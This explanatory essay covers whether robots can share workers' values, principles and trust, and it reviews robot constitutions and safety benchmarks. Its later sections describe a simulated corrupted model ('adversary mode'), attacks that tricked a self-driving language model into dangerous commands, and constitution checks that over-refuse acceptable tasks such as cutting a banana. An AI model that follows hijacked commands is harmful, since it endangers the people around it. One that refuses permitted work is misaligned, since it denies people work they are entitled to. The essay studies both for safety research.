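# Shared values between robots and the people they work with

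## Robots at work, and what values, principles and trust mean

Human–robot collaboration is joint work by a person and a robot on the same task, usually in the same space. For example, a mobile robot brings carts to a warehouse worker, or a rehabilitation robot sets the intensity of a patient's next exercise. Such work involves trade-offs, such as between speed and safety or between quicker recovery and less pain. With older robots, an engineer made these trade-offs in advance by fixing how fast an arm moves and how close it comes to a person. Some newer robots make some of these trade-offs as they work, so researchers in robotics, psychology and philosophy have begun to ask whether a robot and its human partner can hold the same values, whether the partner can tell, and whether sharing values improves their work.

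These disciplines use the same words in different ways, so an example helps. Suppose a warehouse robot lifts crates off a shelf and hands them to a worker, who stacks them on a pallet. The robot can pass each crate as fast as its motors allow, at whatever height its arm reaches, or it can lower the crate to the worker's waist and wait until she has turned round. The slower method moves fewer crates per hour but puts less strain on her back.

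### Values, goals, preferences and principles

A value is something that a person or system treats as worth pursuing or protecting, with a weight relative to other values. Nearly everyone in the warehouse values both speed and the worker's health, but they give them different weights.

Psychologists define values more strictly than this. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values is a standard reference, defines them as deeply held beliefs, closely tied to emotions, that move people towards desirable goals and hold across situations. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) cite that definition but adopt one from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon because it imposes fewer constraints. For Scanlon, to call something good is to claim that it has other properties which give people reasons to treat it in certain ways. On Schwartz's definition,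 a warehouse robot has no values, since as far as anyone can tell it has no emotions. On the thinner definition, a value is whatever gets weight in a decision, so people can compare the robot's weights with the worker's without settling what else, if anything, goes on inside the machine.

A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as having forty crates on the pallet by noon. At noon the worker and the robot have either met the goal or missed it, whereas a value such as health is never completed. A preference is a ranking of the options at hand. For example, a worker may prefer a slow handover to a fast one for a particular crate this morning. Preferences are evidence about values, but they can mislead. A worker who asks for the fast handover at ten to five may care about her back as much as ever but want to catch a bus.

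A principle is a rule of conduct that someone accepts and applies across cases, such as "Never pass a load to a person above shoulder height." Stated this plainly, it differs from a weight because it allows no exceptions, even to save time.

### The same things as arithmetic

A robot that chooses between handovers needs some way to compare them. Roboticists often supply a reward function, the formula by which a robot scores outcomes and so its working statement of what matters. For the handover it could be as short as

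$$R = -t - w \cdot s$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds, $s$ is the strain on the worker on some scale from 0 to 10, and $w$ is the weight on strain. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the fast handover takes 6 seconds and costs 4 points of strain, while the slow one takes 9 seconds and costs 2. The fast one then scores $-6 - 4w$ and the slow one $-9 - 2w$, and the slow one wins once $w$ is greater than 1.5. At $w = 1$ the scores are −10 and −11, so the robot hurries. At $w = 2$ they are −14 and −13, and it waits. The weight is an exchange rate: the number of seconds the robot will give up to spare the worker one point of strain.

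If the engineers leave strain out of the formula, they have set $w$ to zero, even if the company says it values safety. To apply the shoulder-height principle, the engineers instead remove overhead handovers from the list of options before the robot scores anything, so no value of $w$ can make the robot choose one.

This trade-off is messier in real warehouses. *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) found 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon warehouses with robotics, but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025); non-severe ones include strains and repetitive-motion problems. Burtch and his co-authors attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. International Business Times UK's *Amazon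 Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) notes that part of the data comes from 2016 to 2019 and that a comparison between sites cannot show that any particular robot hurt anyone. Amazon responds that its global recordable incident rate improved by 43% between 2019 and 2025, though that figure does not separate robotic sites from conventional ones. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a system that takes over the dangerous lifts and then sets a pace that people must keep up with, and whoever sets that pace has chosen a value of $w$, possibly without writing down a formula.

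### Alignment and sharing

Value alignment is the fit between what a robot pursues and what the people it serves or works with value. In the handover, the robot is aligned with the worker if its $w$ is close to the exchange rate she would choose.

The research literature defines alignment more loosely than that. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some papers define alignment as the coordination of objective functions (formulas like the one above), and others as a match between social norms and values. The review proposes treating alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, which must apply abstract values in varied settings and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Such a conflict could arise in the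 warehouse if the worker would set $w$ at 2 and the shift manager would set it at 1. A robot with a single weight cannot match both, so a description of it as "aligned" needs to specify with whom.

Two partners share values when both act on them and each knows that the other does, which requires more than alignment. Suppose the robot's weight and the worker's are both 2, but nobody has told her. She sees a sluggish machine, steps forward, reaches up and pulls the crate out of the gripper at shoulder height. The robot slowed down to protect her, but she hurt her back anyway because she acted as if the robot gave weight only to speed. The knowledge can also be missing on the robot's side. If the engineers happened to pick the right weight without learning anything about her, the match is luck and may not hold when someone else takes the shift.

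A robot that "knows" a worker's values, in the sense used here, need only hold an estimate of the worker's weights and act on it. Whether that amounts to sharing values in any fuller sense is a philosophical question. McKinlay and colleagues base their review partly on the premise that a mutual understanding of values makes it possible for people to cooperate despite different backgrounds and interests. That is plausible for people, but experiments are needed to find out whether it also holds between a person and a machine.

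### Trust, reliance and cooperation

The usual definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The handover fits each part of this definition. The worker puts her hands under the crate before the gripper opens, so a slip would injure her. She expects the robot to hold on until she has the weight, and she would do so even without a finger on the stop button.

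Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also said that people judge trustworthiness on three grounds: ability, benevolence (wishing the other person well) and integrity. They defined integrity as keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. So a theory of trust written about managers and employees, not robots, already included acceptable principles.

For robots, it is convenient to reduce the three grounds to two. Trust in competence is the expectation that the robot can do what it sets out to do, such as hold an object in its gripper or detect the worker's hands with its camera. Trust in intentions is the expectation that it sets out to do the right thing. A robot may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, but its reward function plays that role, and people wrote that function. A worker can have a lot of one kind of trust and little of the other. She may be sure that the robot will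 never drop a crate and equally sure that somebody has tuned it to wear her out. A different $w$ might ease that second worry, but a better gripper would not. When a questionnaire's only question is "Do you trust this robot?", an answer of three out of seven could be a complaint about the gripper or about the management. This ambiguity matters for testing the theory that similar values produce trust, because the theory is mainly about trust in intentions.

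Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, and reliance is the behaviour of following or depending on the robot, which they can count. *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* describes a University of Michigan experiment that recorded both. Participants played a soldier in a video-game-like search mission with simulated robots, aiming to finish quickly and stay healthy. An aerial robot assessed the danger in a building and recommended whether to send in a second robot as a shield, which protected the soldier's health but took time. The participant accepted or rejected the recommendation, then rated trust on a scale from zero to complete. Trust and reliance can differ in either direction. A player may follow advice from a robot he distrusts because he was going to send the shield anyway, or reject advice from a robot he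 trusts because he is in more of a hurry than it assumes.

Cooperation is doing one's part in a joint task, adjusting to what the partner does and sometimes giving something up for it. It can also happen without trust. A worker on a quota may cooperate with the handover robot all day without trusting it, because she would otherwise miss her target. Mayer and his co-authors similarly argued that people can cooperate without trust when someone else would punish a cheat or when little is at stake. A shift that runs smoothly is therefore poor evidence that the workers trust the machines.

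### Which robots work beside people

The world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That total is a poor measure of collaboration because it includes every factory robot, even arms that no one may approach while they run. Of the new robots, 59% went into handling and machine tending and another 16% into welding and soldering, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. Robots in these jobs typically repeat a programmed motion, so the engineer weighs the options when writing the program and the robot makes no decisions while running it.

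Transport robots are a better guide, because many of them move through buildings where people work. Suppliers sold 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, according to the federation's figures in Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026). That total covers only the 238 suppliers in the federation's sample, not the whole industry. Still, not all transport robots work near people. Amazon has more than a million robots, but International Business Times UK notes that many of them carry shelves inside restricted areas, away from staff.

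Amazon's Proteus shares the floor with people, hauling carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms through dock areas. Amazon said in June 2026 that Proteus was running at 25 fulfilment centres in the United States. The robot steers around people, which already involves a small trade-off between taking a short path and giving them plenty of room. A second Amazon system, STARK, stands next to employees and moves full containers from a conveyor onto carts, but nothing in Amazon's description suggests that it weighs one aim against another.

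The next version of Proteus would weigh competing demands much more. Employees will give it tasks in ordinary language, and Amazon Robotics' vice president Scott Dresser says, "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing." Setting the priority involves values, because if two workers call for a cart at once, the robot decides which of them waits. As of June, Amazon was still piloting this version in its laboratories and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Humanoid robots are further from ordinary work. About 7,000 were sold in 2025, and many of those went to research institutions or to companies collecting data for AI models, the federation's secretary general said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026).

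The robots that people now work beside in large numbers seem to make small choices, about routes and clearances. Robots meant to make larger choices are mostly in pilot projects. This is probably one reason so many studies of trust in robots use simulations, videos or written scenarios.

With a more ambitious robot in the warehouse, it is no longer obvious what the robot and the worker have in common. The robot's code can contain the rule about shoulder height, but can the two share that principle, or does the robot merely behave as if they did? It is also unclear whom the robot is working for. A robot's client is whoever it acts for, and in the warehouse that may well be the company, even though the worker receives the crates. What does acting for someone require of a robot, and what does it owe to the person standing next to it? The robot may also be similar to the worker in two ways that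 are easily confused. Value similarity means that its values agree with hers, while social similarity means that it resembles her in features such as gender, personality, work style or group, whatever its values are. Does either kind of similarity lead people to trust a robot more, or to work better with it?

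## What it would mean for a robot to share a person's principles

Suppose the warehouse worker has for years followed the rule "Never pass a load to a person above shoulder height", and the company's engineers now put a version of it into the handover robot. In one sense she and the robot then share a principle, because neither passes loads that high. A human colleague who shared it would usually also care about people's backs roughly as much as she does, and would follow the rule because overhead lifting injures people. If she and the colleague had agreed on the rule, she could also complain to him directly when he broke it.

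A robot can share a person's principle in at least four senses. It can reach the same verdicts on cases, give the same weights to outcomes, act for the same reasons, or hold to the principle as a mutual commitment that both partners know about. These senses run roughly from least to most demanding, but a robot can meet a later one without meeting all the earlier ones.

### The same verdicts

Two agents reach the same verdicts when they allow and refuse the same things. This is the easiest kind of sharing to check. An engineer could watch the worker for a month, note which handovers she accepts and refuses, and adjust the robot until its answers match hers.

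Different rules can give the same answers. Suppose the worker's shoulders are 140 cm from the floor. Her rule is that no load should go above the shoulders of whoever receives it. The engineers have only watched people hand things to her, so they write "no load above 140 cm".

| Receiver's shoulder height | Height of handover | Worker's rule | Robot's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 cm | 95 cm | allow | allow |
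| 140 cm | 130 cm | allow | allow |
| 140 cm | 150 cm | refuse | refuse |
| 140 cm | 175 cm | refuse | refuse |
| 125 cm | 135 cm | refuse | allow |
| 155 cm | 150 cm | allow | refuse |

The top four rows come from the month of watching, and the robot gets all of them right. Then a shorter colleague takes over the shift, and the robot passes her a crate ten centimetres above her shoulders. Another year of watching the original worker would not have helped, because the two rules give different results only for people of other heights. The engineers need a case where the rules differ, and they will look for one only if they already suspect that the worker's rule is not about height from the floor.

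Infinitely many other rules also fit the record. For example, "No load above 140 cm, except on Sundays" fits if the record includes no observations from a Sunday. A good record therefore supports predictions about new cases only if those cases resemble the old ones in relevant ways, and someone has to know which ways are relevant.

People can misread each other like this too, but the worker can more easily guess which rule a human colleague follows. He has shoulders himself, so he can guess that the rule is more likely to be "it hurts to lift things up there" than anything about Sundays.

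### The same weights

A robot and a worker can also agree on verdicts while caring about strain to different degrees. Under the handover formula, $R = -t - w \cdot s$, the slow handover (9 seconds, 2 points of strain) scored higher than the fast one (6 seconds, 4 points) for any weight $w$ above 1.5. If the worker's weight is 2 and the robot's is 5, they agree on every ordinary crate.

Suppose the next crate comes from the far end of the shelf, so lowering it to the worker's waist takes 14 seconds instead of 9. The strain is the same. At the worker's weight on strain, the fast handover scores −14 and the slow one −18, so she prefers the fast one. At the robot's weight, the scores are −26 and −24, so it chooses the slow one. Neither partner's values have changed. They now disagree because the slow handover scores higher only at a weight above 4, and the robot's weight is above that while the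 worker's is below.

If the robot's weight were also 2, this disagreement would disappear, and so would similar ones about crates nobody has tried yet. Matching weights is roughly what some computer scientists mean by value alignment. McKinlay and colleagues suggest that this usage probably goes back to an influential 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach in which a robot learns a person's reward function while working for them.

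A robot and a worker with the same weights can still reach different judgments, because the robot applies its weights only to what it measures. If the worker has an old shoulder injury that the camera cannot detect, a lift that the robot scores at 2 may be a 5 for her. The shoulder-height rule allows no exceptions, so to share it, partners with the same weights must also rule out the same options before they weigh the rest.

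### The same reasons

The worker refuses overhead loads because they injure people. It is less clear what reason the robot could have. If the engineers deleted overhead handovers from its list of options, its calculations include nothing about backs or shoulders. If the robot instead calculates bodily strain from the load's weight and height, strain at least affects what it does.

One way to test whether behaviour depends on a reason is to remove the reason and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the box on the top shelf is an empty cardboard one. The worker might well take it overhead, since the reason for her rule is gone. The robot with the deleted option still refuses. The robot that scores strain calculates a score near zero and hands the box over.

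Philosophers call this a functional account, in which something counts as a belief, an intention or a reason because of its causes and effects, not what it is made of. By that standard, strain is the scoring robot's reason for going slowly.

This is a limited reason, though. The worker can explain that strain matters because it hurts, because she has rent to pay, and because she wants to be able to lift her grandchildren. The robot's explanation stops at $w$, and any further reason belongs to the company. Suppose the company chose $w = 2$ to reduce compensation claims, and the worker would have chosen the same weight. The company then brings in agency staff, whose claims go to the agency. Its reason now favours a lower weight for those staff, but the worker's reasons do not.

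Three philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) sets out their argument in order to criticise it. Under just war theory, a state that goes to war with a just cause must do so because of that cause. The three philosophers extend this requirement to each life-and-death decision on the battlefield. On the accounts they discuss, acting for a reason requires a certain attitude, such as believing that something counts in favour of an act, and they deny that AI can have such attitudes. They conclude that an autonomous weapon cannot meet the requirement, even if it hits only legitimate targets.

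To support this, they imagine a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in harming people but does not treat harm as a reason to hold back. He joins the army in a just war, perhaps because he loves following orders. He spares civilians, uses no more force than the rules allow and is very effective. They argue that anyone who finds it wrong to send him should also find it wrong to send the machine.

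Their moral requirement concerns life and death, so it does not forbid a robot to hand over crates. They also qualify it heavily, treating it as a strong consideration that others could outweigh. But their claim about what machines lack would apply in a warehouse too. If they are right, the handover robot is like a colleague who always passes crates at waist height but has never taken anyone's pain as a reason to do so.

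Dombrovszki replies that armies put responsibility on commanders, so it may be enough if the commander gives the order for the right reason. He adds that developers deliberately build military robots without a moral sense so that they follow orders precisely, which makes the likeness to the sociopath unsurprising. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. Young argues that a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable even to a soldier who will probably act for the right one. Similarly, the warehouse robot would never pass the worker all the heavy crates at head height out of a grudge, as a human colleague might.

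These are decent arguments for using the machine, but neither gives it reasons of its own. They could justify buying the handover robot without supporting the claim that it shares the worker's principle.

The functional account answers the objection more directly. If believing that strain counts against a handover just means having a state that represents strain and steers the robot away from it, the scoring robot has a crude form of that belief. Purves and his co-authors could reply that a number in a formula is not a judgement that anything matters. That dispute is about the nature of belief, and tests with cardboard boxes can't settle it. Such tests can show how closely the robot's treatment of strain follows what the worker would count as harm. A robot that passed many varied tests would be a much better partner than the sociopath appears to be from his orderly record, because its good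 conduct would depend on the harm and not only on its orders.

### A mutual commitment

Two people can have the same reasons without acting together. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, has spent decades studying what acting together requires. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to each other to avoid colliding but are not walking together.

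The roboticist Guy Hoffman summarised Michael Bratman's 1992 article "Shared Cooperative Activity" in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003). According to Hoffman, Bratman held that partners in a shared cooperative activity respond to each other's actions and intentions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other's part in it. Bratman then asked what intentions would produce these three features. Each partner must intend the joint activity, under a description that does not already assume cooperation, and must intend it to proceed through subplans that mesh. All this must be common knowledge between them. Bratman weakened the demand for support to "minimal cooperative stability", which means that each would help the other in at least some relevant circumstances.

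The 2022 version has five conditions, which Bratman illustrates with two people travelling to Boston. The conditions describe an activity rather than a principle, but the activity can include a principle. For example, the robot and the worker could be filling a pallet without overhead loads.

Each partner has to intend that they do this together. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture for a cognitive and interactive robot* (2016) adopts a modest definition of intention from psychology, in which a goal is a representation of a desired state and an intention is a plan of action chosen to reach it. Bratman expects more. Whoever has an intention should work out the means, rule out plans that conflict with it, and keep it unless new information turns up. Planning software can do all of that. Hoffman doubts that anyone can intend another person's actions. Bratman answers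 that I can intend that *we* act if I have good grounds to think that you will keep to the plan as long as I do.

Each partner must also intend the work to go ahead partly through the other's intention. In Bratman's example, two people are not travelling together if one throws the other into the boot of the car. Similarly, a robot that released crates in mid-air, so that the worker had to catch them, would fail this condition even though the pallet got filled. To meet it, the robot must estimate what the worker is trying to do, and its planner must reject plans that would get the crates stacked whatever she intends.

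The partners' subplans must also fit together, and each partner must adjust to the other. If the worker wants heavy crates at the bottom of the pallet, the robot has to send those down first. The 2016 architecture paper lists the skills this takes, such as recognising what a partner is doing, predicting their goal from their actions and their actions from their goal, and negotiating a shared plan. The handover robot would need only a narrow version of each skill.

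Each partner's intention must also last if, and only if, the other's does. The robot can stop when the worker walks away, and she will stop when it does, because neither can fill the pallet alone. Bratman accepts this practical dependence as a basis, along with promises or the fact that the trip would be no fun alone. The condition could fail in the warehouse because the shift manager can send the robot elsewhere with one command. He can also reassign a human colleague, but the colleague would probably say something to the worker before leaving.

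Finally, these facts must be largely open, so that each partner can learn them from evidence. The worker in the previous section who pulled the crate down at shoulder height had no idea why the robot was slow. Many robots today probably fail this condition, but a light or a spoken phrase may be enough to fix it.

So a robot could meet every condition in a functional sense, at least for a task this narrow. Bratman is writing about people and does not extend his account to software. But he allows that the more complicated contents of an intention may be implicit in someone's dispositions, and that various psychological mechanisms may function in the way his conditions describe. He also claims only that the conditions are sufficient for acting together, so a robot that failed one might still be a partner.

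On Bratman's account, partners can share an intention while having different reasons for it. Two people may intend to travel to Boston together, one for the museums and the other for a funeral. So mutual commitment, the most demanding kind of sharing, does not require the same reasons for acting. Even if Purves and his co-authors are right that a robot never acts for moral reasons, a robot and a person could still fill a pallet together in Bratman's sense.

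Gilbert thinks Bratman leaves out joint commitment, which she considers essential to shared intention. People who are jointly committed have obligations to each other, and each has the standing to demand that the other do their part. They need not have agreed to anything. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. Gilbert thinks this is enough for a shared intention. Bratman replies that the members of a string quartet could still play beautifully together even if they had all been reading Ayn Rand and insisted that they owed each other nothing. He thinks partners often have obligations to each other, but that acting together doesn't require them.

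A robot does much worse on Gilbert's account than on Bratman's. If it passes a crate overhead, the worker can shout at it, but it is hard to see what it would mean for the robot to have wronged her. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will need to interpret and respond to human blame, since they will certainly make mistakes. A handover robot could likewise lower its arm when the worker shouts "Not up there!" Her complaint would then be effective, but it is doubtful that the robot would be answerable to her, because turning a dial would have the same effect.

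### Minds, selves and sore backs

A more practical worry is that people will not accept such a partner. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass challenged the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing a work team with robots*, quote their argument that robots, "lacking humanlike mental models and a sense of self", may prove untrustworthy, and that human teams will reject them. A mental model is a working picture of the task and of the people doing it. A colleague with a good mental model might notice a worker rubbing her shoulder and pass the next crate lower before she asks.

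Savela and colleagues tested part of the prediction on two American samples, of 1,003 and 969 people, none of whom met a robot. In the larger study, participants imagined starting a new job on a team of five, where their teammates were four people, three people and a robot, or four robots. They then answered questions about how much they identified with the team, including how strong a bond they felt and how similar they were to its members. Participants identified less with the team when it included a robot.

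This result fits the idea that people are reluctant to have robots as teammates. It does little to explain why, because participants weren't told what the robots could do or whether the robots had anything like a mental model. Participants may have reacted to the word "robot" itself. Identifying less with an imaginary team is also different from refusing to work with a real machine.

According to *Intentional joint agency* (2013), philosophers' accounts of shared intention typically presuppose demanding skills in understanding other minds, yet young children seem to act together with others long before they have those skills. The article therefore proposes a "lite" notion of shared intention. If a toddler can help build a tower without a full theory of what her father believes, a robot may not need a humanlike mental model of a worker to help her fill a pallet, only one that is good enough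 for that task.

Joint work requires a robot to have a sense of self in one limited respect. It must keep track of which actions are its own and who counts as "we", and it can do that with ordinary bookkeeping. But a human sense of self also includes a stake in what happens. A colleague who drops a crate on someone may lose his job and reputation and feel guilty, and a worker relies on that when she puts her hands under the load. The robot has no such stake, so her assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the gripper or the company's liability. This is a real difference even if the robot's model of her is excellent.

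Care ethicists hold that the norms of good care grow out of a particular relationship, through listening, physical contact and response, rather than from a list of rules. Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, describes empathy as a felt acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability, and holds that predicting the right emotion to display is not enough. Respess warns that accepting the display as a substitute might unknowingly endorse sociopathic caregiving. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack many capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy.

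A rehabilitation robot sets the intensity of a patient's next exercise using a force sensor and a pain score from 0 to 10. A physiotherapist who raises the intensity knows what pain is like, and the patient knows this. When the patient says "four" through gritted teeth, the physiotherapist may suspect that he is too proud to admit his pain is a seven.

The best reply is that understanding a vulnerability does not require having it. Most physiotherapists have never had a stroke, and they learn what their patients go through from patients' reports, their facial expressions and the results of treatment. A robot could learn from much the same evidence, and might in time learn about proud men as well. Respess concedes that it is not completely implausible that robots could reflect and learn through dynamic interaction. He also concedes that an impartial AI expert might even help in work such as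 psychotherapy, where carers can become too absorbed in a client's feelings.

However, a physiotherapist who has never had a stroke has still been hurt, tired and frightened, and starts from that experience. Like the colleague's shoulders in the warehouse, her own body makes some readings of another person much more likely than others before she has any evidence. A robot has to make up for that with more observations or help from its designers, which seems quite feasible when the work involves crates. The care ethicists have a stronger case when a patient starts to cry halfway through an exercise, because the right response depends on things that neither the patient nor the robot could have specified beforehand.

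### Getting by with less

Joint work may not need most of this. *Cooperation: With or Without Shared Intentions* disputes the common view that all cooperative activities require shared intentions, and argues that people who do share intentions may still fail to cooperate. Much of what robots do around warehouse staff is more like sharing a pavement, as in Gilbert's example, than playing in a string quartet. A cart robot that gives people enough room needs no commitment to them. Reliable verdicts within a well-tested range, a weight close to the worker's and a clear signal of what the robot is about to do would probably be enough even for the handover on most days.

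A robot that estimates a worker's strain by camera from her posture can give strain the right weight and still fail to protect her when conditions change. If she starts wearing a loose winter jacket, the camera loses the line of her back, the strain score drops to zero, and the robot speeds up. A colleague who went slowly for the sake of her back would slow down again when he saw her wince, because he would know the score was meant to protect her back. If the robot doesn't share that reason, someone outside the pair has to notice that the score no longer measures strain.

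Or the company might install an update overnight that lowers $w$ from 2 to 1. In the morning the robot looks the same but works faster. A manager could also tell a human colleague to work faster, and he might well obey, but he could object first, or at least warn his partner before he swung the first crate. Engineers can make the robot announce any change to its weights at the start of a shift, but it is harder to make a robot that owes her that warning. If the warning never comes, she has to complain to the company, because the company was responsible for keeping any promise about her back.

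## Written principles for robots, and whether people agree with them

The handover robot keeps to the shoulder-height rule because its engineers removed overhead handovers from its options. Some newer robots run on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. The company can include "Never pass a load to a person above shoulder height" in the instructions the model processes before each task, and the worker can read the same sentence on the wall.

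That is a convenient way to state a common principle, but it lacks the guarantee of a deletion, because the model has to interpret the rule and may misapply or ignore it. It also leaves open whose agreement makes a rule right.

### From a sentence to a refusal

Researchers call such a list of rules a robot constitution. Suppose the worker asks the robot for a box on the top shelf. A vision-language model, which handles pictures as well as text, describes what the camera shows. A language model receives this description, the constitution and her request, and proposes an action, such as passing the box straight across at 170 cm. A further query checks whether the proposal breaks any of the rules. If it does, the robot refuses, ideally citing the rule. Otherwise, the proposal goes to the software that moves the arm.

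This check can go wrong even if the model is trying to comply. A vague rule, such as one against "unsafe" handovers, leaves the model to decide what it covers. Rules can also conflict, as when the worker orders the robot to pass the box overhead and the constitution requires the robot both to obey her and to keep her safe. The check also only works on hazards the robot has detected. If the description mentions a box but not the liquid dripping from it, the model won't apply any rule about chemicals.

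The AI laboratory Google DeepMind tried the method on a fleet of one-armed office robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months. The robots were collecting training data, so the language model had to generate tasks as well as check them.

The researchers wrote the constitution by hand. It began with a version of the Three Laws of Robotics from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. The researchers moved self-protection above obedience because they thought the robots were in more danger from people's requests than people were from the robots. They also dropped Asimov's clause forbidding a robot to allow harm through inaction. Other rules forbade tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical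 equipment, and lifting anything heavier than a book.

In 64 ordinary scenes, the model proposed 259 tasks, and the researchers judged that 31 of them should have been rejected as unsafe or impossible. The check rejected 17 of those 31, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The researchers considered it better to reject acceptable tasks than to let bad ones through. The other 14 bad tasks reached human operators, who refused them.

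The team then set up five scenes to provoke bad proposals, using knives and similar items, lifelike toy animals and people. With no constitution at either step, only 5 of the 34 tasks that got through were acceptable. With the constitution at both steps, 25 of 30 were acceptable, which still left one in six unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues also had other safeguards. The arms stopped if the force on a joint passed a threshold, staff removed dangerous objects beforehand, and a supervisor kept the robots in sight unless a barrier enclosed them. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a later report from the same laboratory, also treats reasoning about what is safe as one layer, with separate low-level systems to do things like avoid collisions.

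### Rules that a model writes

A few handwritten rules cover only a small part of what can go wrong in a kitchen or a hospital ward. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model write the rules instead. They started with images of homes and offices from cameras on robots and on people's heads. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a way to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator redrew it. Gemini then invented a job for the robot in that scene, wrote good, bad and neutral instructions, and wrote rules to block the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

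A program assembled a constitution by going through a long list of such rules and adding each one only if it was not already covered and caused no ethical conflict. The model could then amend the rules by generating a case where a rule gave a bad result, rewriting the rule to handle it, and repeating. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut, so the amended law includes minimising harm.

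The researchers tested the results on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The situations come from the altered images, injury reports from American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. People supplied 1,140 labels for the evaluation questions, and a vote settled the preferred answer where opinions could differ. The agreement rate is the share of the model's answers that match these labels.

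The model answered the questions under each constitution in two modes. In adversary mode, the prompt told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution, if it had one. This mode simulates a robot whose underlying model someone has corrupted.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
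| "You Decide" | 76.1% | 29.9% | 53.0% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Nearly all of the difference between the 84.3% in the bottom row and the 58.6% with no constitution comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, the 128 rules add about four points. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the model without rules had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, while the others had to say whether it violated the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the question about undesirability is more ambiguous. The top constitution was also selected from 339, so some of its lead is probably luck.

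These results suggest that a well-behaved model already agrees with the raters most of the time, and that detailed rules mainly protect against a badly behaved one. In normal mode, "Do no harm" alone was enough to reach 86.3% agreement. In adversary mode, a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" works better because the model can apply it without judging what is good.

A separate test of attacks on a self-driving system suggests something similar. In seven cases, an attacker had already tricked the system's language model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. A second model checking the commands caught all seven without a constitution, as long as its prompt told it to reason in steps and reminded it that the situation was real. Seven cases are very few, but the independent check seems to have mattered more here than the constitution.

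The researchers' best argument for written rules is that people can read and change them. A shared text also gives a common standard to models that learned different things in training. By contrast, *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes training some of the laboratory's robot models directly on ASIMOV-type questions, which leaves no list for a worker to inspect. But the winning constitution runs to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. A worker is not going to read all of that, so she would not know which rules the robot follows, even if she would have approved of every one. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems a good compromise.

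Some of the rules are odd, so it matters that people read them. One told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which could make sense in a clinic but would severely limit a delivery robot. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because the constitution protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers call the banana objection a failure of common sense but treat the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

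That disagreement limits what we can conclude from any agreement rate. Sermanet and colleagues say that the people a robot will serve should vote on its desirable behaviour, and that collecting labels from many places and groups was beyond the scope of their work. The model that writes the rules is also a source of bias. Abbo and Belpaeme warn in *Values in Social Robots* that language models' training data reflects the values of a particular subset of the population. The 84.3% rate therefore measures agreement with one set of raters, and night-shift workers in a particular warehouse might vote differently.

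### What a good score can hide

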